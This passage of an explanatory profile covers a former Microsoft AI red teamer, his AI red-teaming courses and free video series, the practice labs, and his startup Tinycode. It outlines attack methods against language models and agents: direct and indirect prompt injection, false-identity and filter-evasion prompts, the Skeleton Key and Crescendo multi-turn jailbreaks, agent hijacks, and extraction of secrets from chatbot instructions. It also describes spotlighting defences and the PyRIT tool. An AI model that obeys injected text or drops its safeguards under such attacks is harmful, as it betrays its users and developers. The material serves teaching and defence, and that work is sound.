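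The claim about dozens of operations is plausible, since the team had completed more than 80 by October 2024 and Lopez had probably been at Microsoft for most of the period when it was testing generative AI. Microsoft has not published a list of the operations or said who led them. It has also not released the prompts and detailed results from its CBRN tests, perhaps because attackers could learn from them which questions work.

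## Teaching AI red teaming and founding Tinycode

Lopez's first known course outside Microsoft was at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. He and Amanda Minnich taught "AI Red Teaming in Practice" over two days, with material adapted from training for Microsoft's other red teams. He taught versions of the course after leaving Microsoft, and teaching is the only work Tinycode is publicly known to do.

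### The courses

Black Hat's *BHUS24 Training Map* (2024) lists two runs of the first course, on 3–4 and 5–6 August. Microsoft also named Martin Pouliot as a speaker in its guide to the conference. Minnich and Lopez taught the course online that November, according to Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice (Online)* (2024). In April 2025 they took it to Black Hat Asia in Singapore, and Black Hat's *BHA25 One Pager* (2025) lists it. NDC Conferences also advertised a workshop version with Lopez.

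On 9 July 2025 Microsoft released a free series of ten videos based on the introductory part of the training. Black Hat's *BHUS25 Training Map* (2025) lists a new course by Minnich and Lopez, "Breaking GenAI", for that August. Lopez was scheduled to teach "AI Red Teaming: Attacks on LLMs, Agents, and Multimodal Systems" alone in Europe that December, according to Black Hat's *BHEU25 Training Map* (2025). LLMs are large language models, and multimodal systems handle images or sound as well as text. Black Hat's *BHA26 One Pager* (2026) lists a Tinycode course with the same title in Singapore on 21–22 April 2026.

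A recorded Black Hat course is also available from Informa Connect for $799. Students need to be able to write Python scripts but don't need AI security experience.

### What students learn

In Microsoft's free series *AI Red Teaming 101*, the team first teaches how models work, then manual attacks, then defences, and finally automation.

Students with a background in conventional security first have to adjust their idea of red teaming. Minnich and Lopez explain in *AI Red Teaming 101* that a conventional red team usually tries to avoid detection by the defenders. In AI red teaming, the developers normally know about the testers.

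Minnich then explains why models are vulnerable. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes harmful material. Developers later train it to refuse certain requests, but a change of wording or tone can make those refusals fail. The application around the model creates another weakness, because it joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents into one stream of text.

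The first attacks, prompt injections, exploit this second weakness. The course calls the hidden kind "indirect" and adds a "direct" kind, in which the user types the malicious instructions. In Minnich's example of a direct attack, a user got a car dealer's chatbot to sell an SUV for one dollar in 2023. The chatbot had no link to a payment system, so the dealer lost no money but had to shut the chatbot down. Lopez teaches the indirect kind. In his demonstration, he changes a line on a mock cooking website, and a chatbot that should summarise the page writes a poem in Spanish instead.

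Students go on to single-turn attacks, such as claiming a false identity, appealing to the model's apparent sympathy, or disguising words that a filter would block. Lopez then covers two multi-turn attacks that Microsoft published in 2024. Skeleton Key is meant to get the model to relax its rules for the rest of the conversation. Lopez said Crescendo, the gradual approach that PyRIT can automate, was one of the attacks the AI Red Team used most.

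He also teaches the episode on defence, which is mainly about "spotlighting", a way of helping a model distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text. He describes three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts markers around a document and tells the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker can get around this by adding fake markers.
- **Data marking** puts a special character between all the words of the document. Lopez said that he learned during the research that this can fail in languages written without spaces.
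- **Encoding** converts the whole document into a code such as Base64, so that it looks nothing like the real instructions. The model has to be able to read the code. GPT-3.5 sometimes struggled, according to Lopez, but GPT-4 and later models did not.

Lopez said that "we" had developed and published spotlighting. This and his remark about the research suggest that he worked on defences as well as attacks at Microsoft.

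In the last three episodes, Lopez introduces PyRIT, and Nina Chikanov, another of its developers, demonstrates it. Some of her examples are useful because they go wrong or give unclear results. In one, PyRIT has three messages to get instructions for making a weapon, and the model refuses every time. A longer attack might have worked, so the result does not prove that the model is safe. In another, the scorer counts any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack. Chikanov points out that testers may need to change the scorer to match their own idea of harm.

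The recorded Black Hat course follows a similar order but adds an introduction to agents after multi-turn attacks. It ends with content and societal harms, including bias, persuasion and deception. Students also learn to explain technical findings to the people who decide what to do about them.

### The practical exercises

Minnich, Lopez and Pouliot have made 12 of the course's exercises available to anyone as *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*. Students attack chatbots in a modified version of the application Chat Copilot. In some exercises they look for the contents of a password file or a secret word in the chatbot's instructions. In others they alter a mock web page or use Crescendo to obtain forbidden content.

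Six of the exercises are easy, four are medium and two are hard. The difficulty depends partly on the defences. Three of the easy exercises use Crescendo with the safety filters switched off, so the student has to overcome only the model's own training. Two later exercises repeat one of these attacks with guardrails in place. A student who tries the attack with and without guardrails can see which defences come from the model and which from the software around it.

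In the exercises on harmful content, someone has to judge the replies. In the original training, software let reviewers read the students' conversations, score them and give feedback. The public version does not use this software, so students working alone have to judge for themselves whether they have succeeded, and they miss some of the best practice in assessing harm.

### From chat models to agents

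The courses have moved from chat models towards agents since 2024. NDC Conferences named GPT, Stable Diffusion and LLaMA, which produce text or images from prompts, as the main examples in its workshop. The title of Lopez's 2026 course includes both agents and language models, and the recorded course covers "agent hijacks", in which an attacker takes control of an agent's actions.

The change was gradual. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice (Online)* lists LangChain and Semantic Kernel among the tools for the earlier course. Developers use both to connect models to outside data and software, so students may have worked with simple agents from the start. The free series had no episode on agents in July 2025, but one of Lopez's examples was an email assistant that an attacker could use to search a person's inbox and send out what it found. The harm comes from the assistant's actions, as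 with an agent.

The tools also changed. The earlier description includes Counterfit, which the AI Red Team had built for older kinds of models, but leaves out PyRIT. The team may have written that description before PyRIT's release in February 2024. The recorded course uses PyRIT and garak, and its outline does not mention Counterfit.

### Views on red teaming

Most of Lopez's known public statements come from the video series. The course descriptions contain stronger opinions, but they are advertisements, and he signed none of them.

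According to the NDC workshop description, red teaming has become mandatory for foundation models and high-risk AI applications. The description cites the European Union's AI Act and a recent White House order on AI. The claim is only partly right. The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. Providers of high-risk applications must manage risks, test their systems and protect them against attacks such as manipulated inputs. Red teaming is a sensible way to do some of this, but the Act does not specifically require it for those applications.

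The executive order was almost certainly the one President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so it no longer supports the claim. Microsoft's commitment to red team its own high-risk systems is company policy and does not bind anyone else.

A second view is that testers should look for security flaws and harmful content together, because the two often overlap. This is probably Lopez's own statement, since it comes in the opening video straight after a passage on the risks of generative AI that he seems to be presenting, although the transcript does not identify the speakers. The argument is reasonable. Hidden text that takes control of an assistant could make it leak a password or abuse the user, and a tester looking for only one of these might miss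 the other. The course descriptions also include both kinds of problem, listing ordinary software flaws, flaws specific to AI, and failures of "responsible AI", Microsoft's term for issues such as harmful content and bias.

The courses also encourage people to learn by attacking working systems. In the videos, Lopez demonstrates attacks in the labs, which he directs viewers to. The targets are applications built for teaching, and nothing in the material encourages practising on products that other people use. To learn about real failures, students on the Singapore course studied vulnerabilities that the AI Red Team had found in Microsoft products, according to the description in Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*.

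On automation, Lopez kept to Microsoft's position that PyRIT should support human testers, not replace them.

### Leaving Microsoft

The videos show that Lopez left the AI Red Team before he left Microsoft. He introduced himself as a principal offensive AI scientist on the company's Autonomous Defense and Protection Team (ADAPT), where he led offensive work and created simulated attacks to improve Microsoft's security. He also said that he had used machine learning to study malware in his earlier work on critical infrastructure, before he began red teaming AI systems.

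The new job seems to have involved using AI to attack other systems as well as attacking AI. A Microsoft advertisement for a post with the same title, *Principal Offensive AI Scientist*, describes work on AI for offensive security operations. The person hired would develop and test attack techniques and share the results with defence teams. Lopez's own duties may have differed.

The dated records give a fairly clear order of events:

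| Date | Event | Affiliation given for Lopez |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 April 2025 | Black Hat Asia | Microsoft AI Red Team |
| 9 July 2025 | Release of *AI Red Teaming 101* | Microsoft ADAPT |
| 2–5 August 2025 | Black Hat USA | Microsoft AI Red Team |
| 8–9 December 2025 | Black Hat Europe | None |
| 23 March 2026 | RSA Conference | Founder of Tinycode |

The August entry is probably out of date about his team, since Microsoft had already released the videos. The December programme doesn't list his employer, which could mean that he had left, but it also lists other trainers by name alone. The safest conclusion is that he left Microsoft between about July 2025 and 23 March 2026. If he spent four years there, he probably joined no earlier than the middle of 2021.

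Informa Connect's page for the recorded Black Hat course names "Tinycode, LLC" as a partner but still describes Lopez as a senior security researcher on Microsoft's AI Red Team. He may have started the company while he worked at Microsoft, but an outdated biography is a simpler explanation. The page calls Minnich a principal research manager, her title in the July 2025 videos, whereas Microsoft had called her a senior researcher in August 2024. The page therefore probably dates from 2025 or later, and Lopez had left the job it describes by July 2025.

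### Tinycode

RSA Conference describes Tinycode as a "venture-backed startup" that helps organisations build and deploy safe and secure AI systems. The recorded course's page similarly gives the company's mission as making sure that customers' AI systems are "not only useful, but also safe and secure". Neither description makes clear whether Tinycode sells software, tests systems for clients or does both.

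Lopez's speaker biography describes Tinycode as "venture-backed", which normally means that professional investors have bought part of a company in the hope that it will grow quickly. The biography gives no investor or amount. The course page lists the company as "Tinycode, LLC", while the April 2026 programme lists it as "Tiny Code, INC." Venture investors generally prefer to buy shares in a corporation, so a change from an LLC to a corporation would fit with raising money, but the difference could equally be a careless listing.

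Web searches in December 2026 found no website, named investors, co-founders, products or press coverage for Tinycode. It may still be active, since many young companies say little before they have something to sell. For now, the Black Hat courses are the only public evidence of its work.
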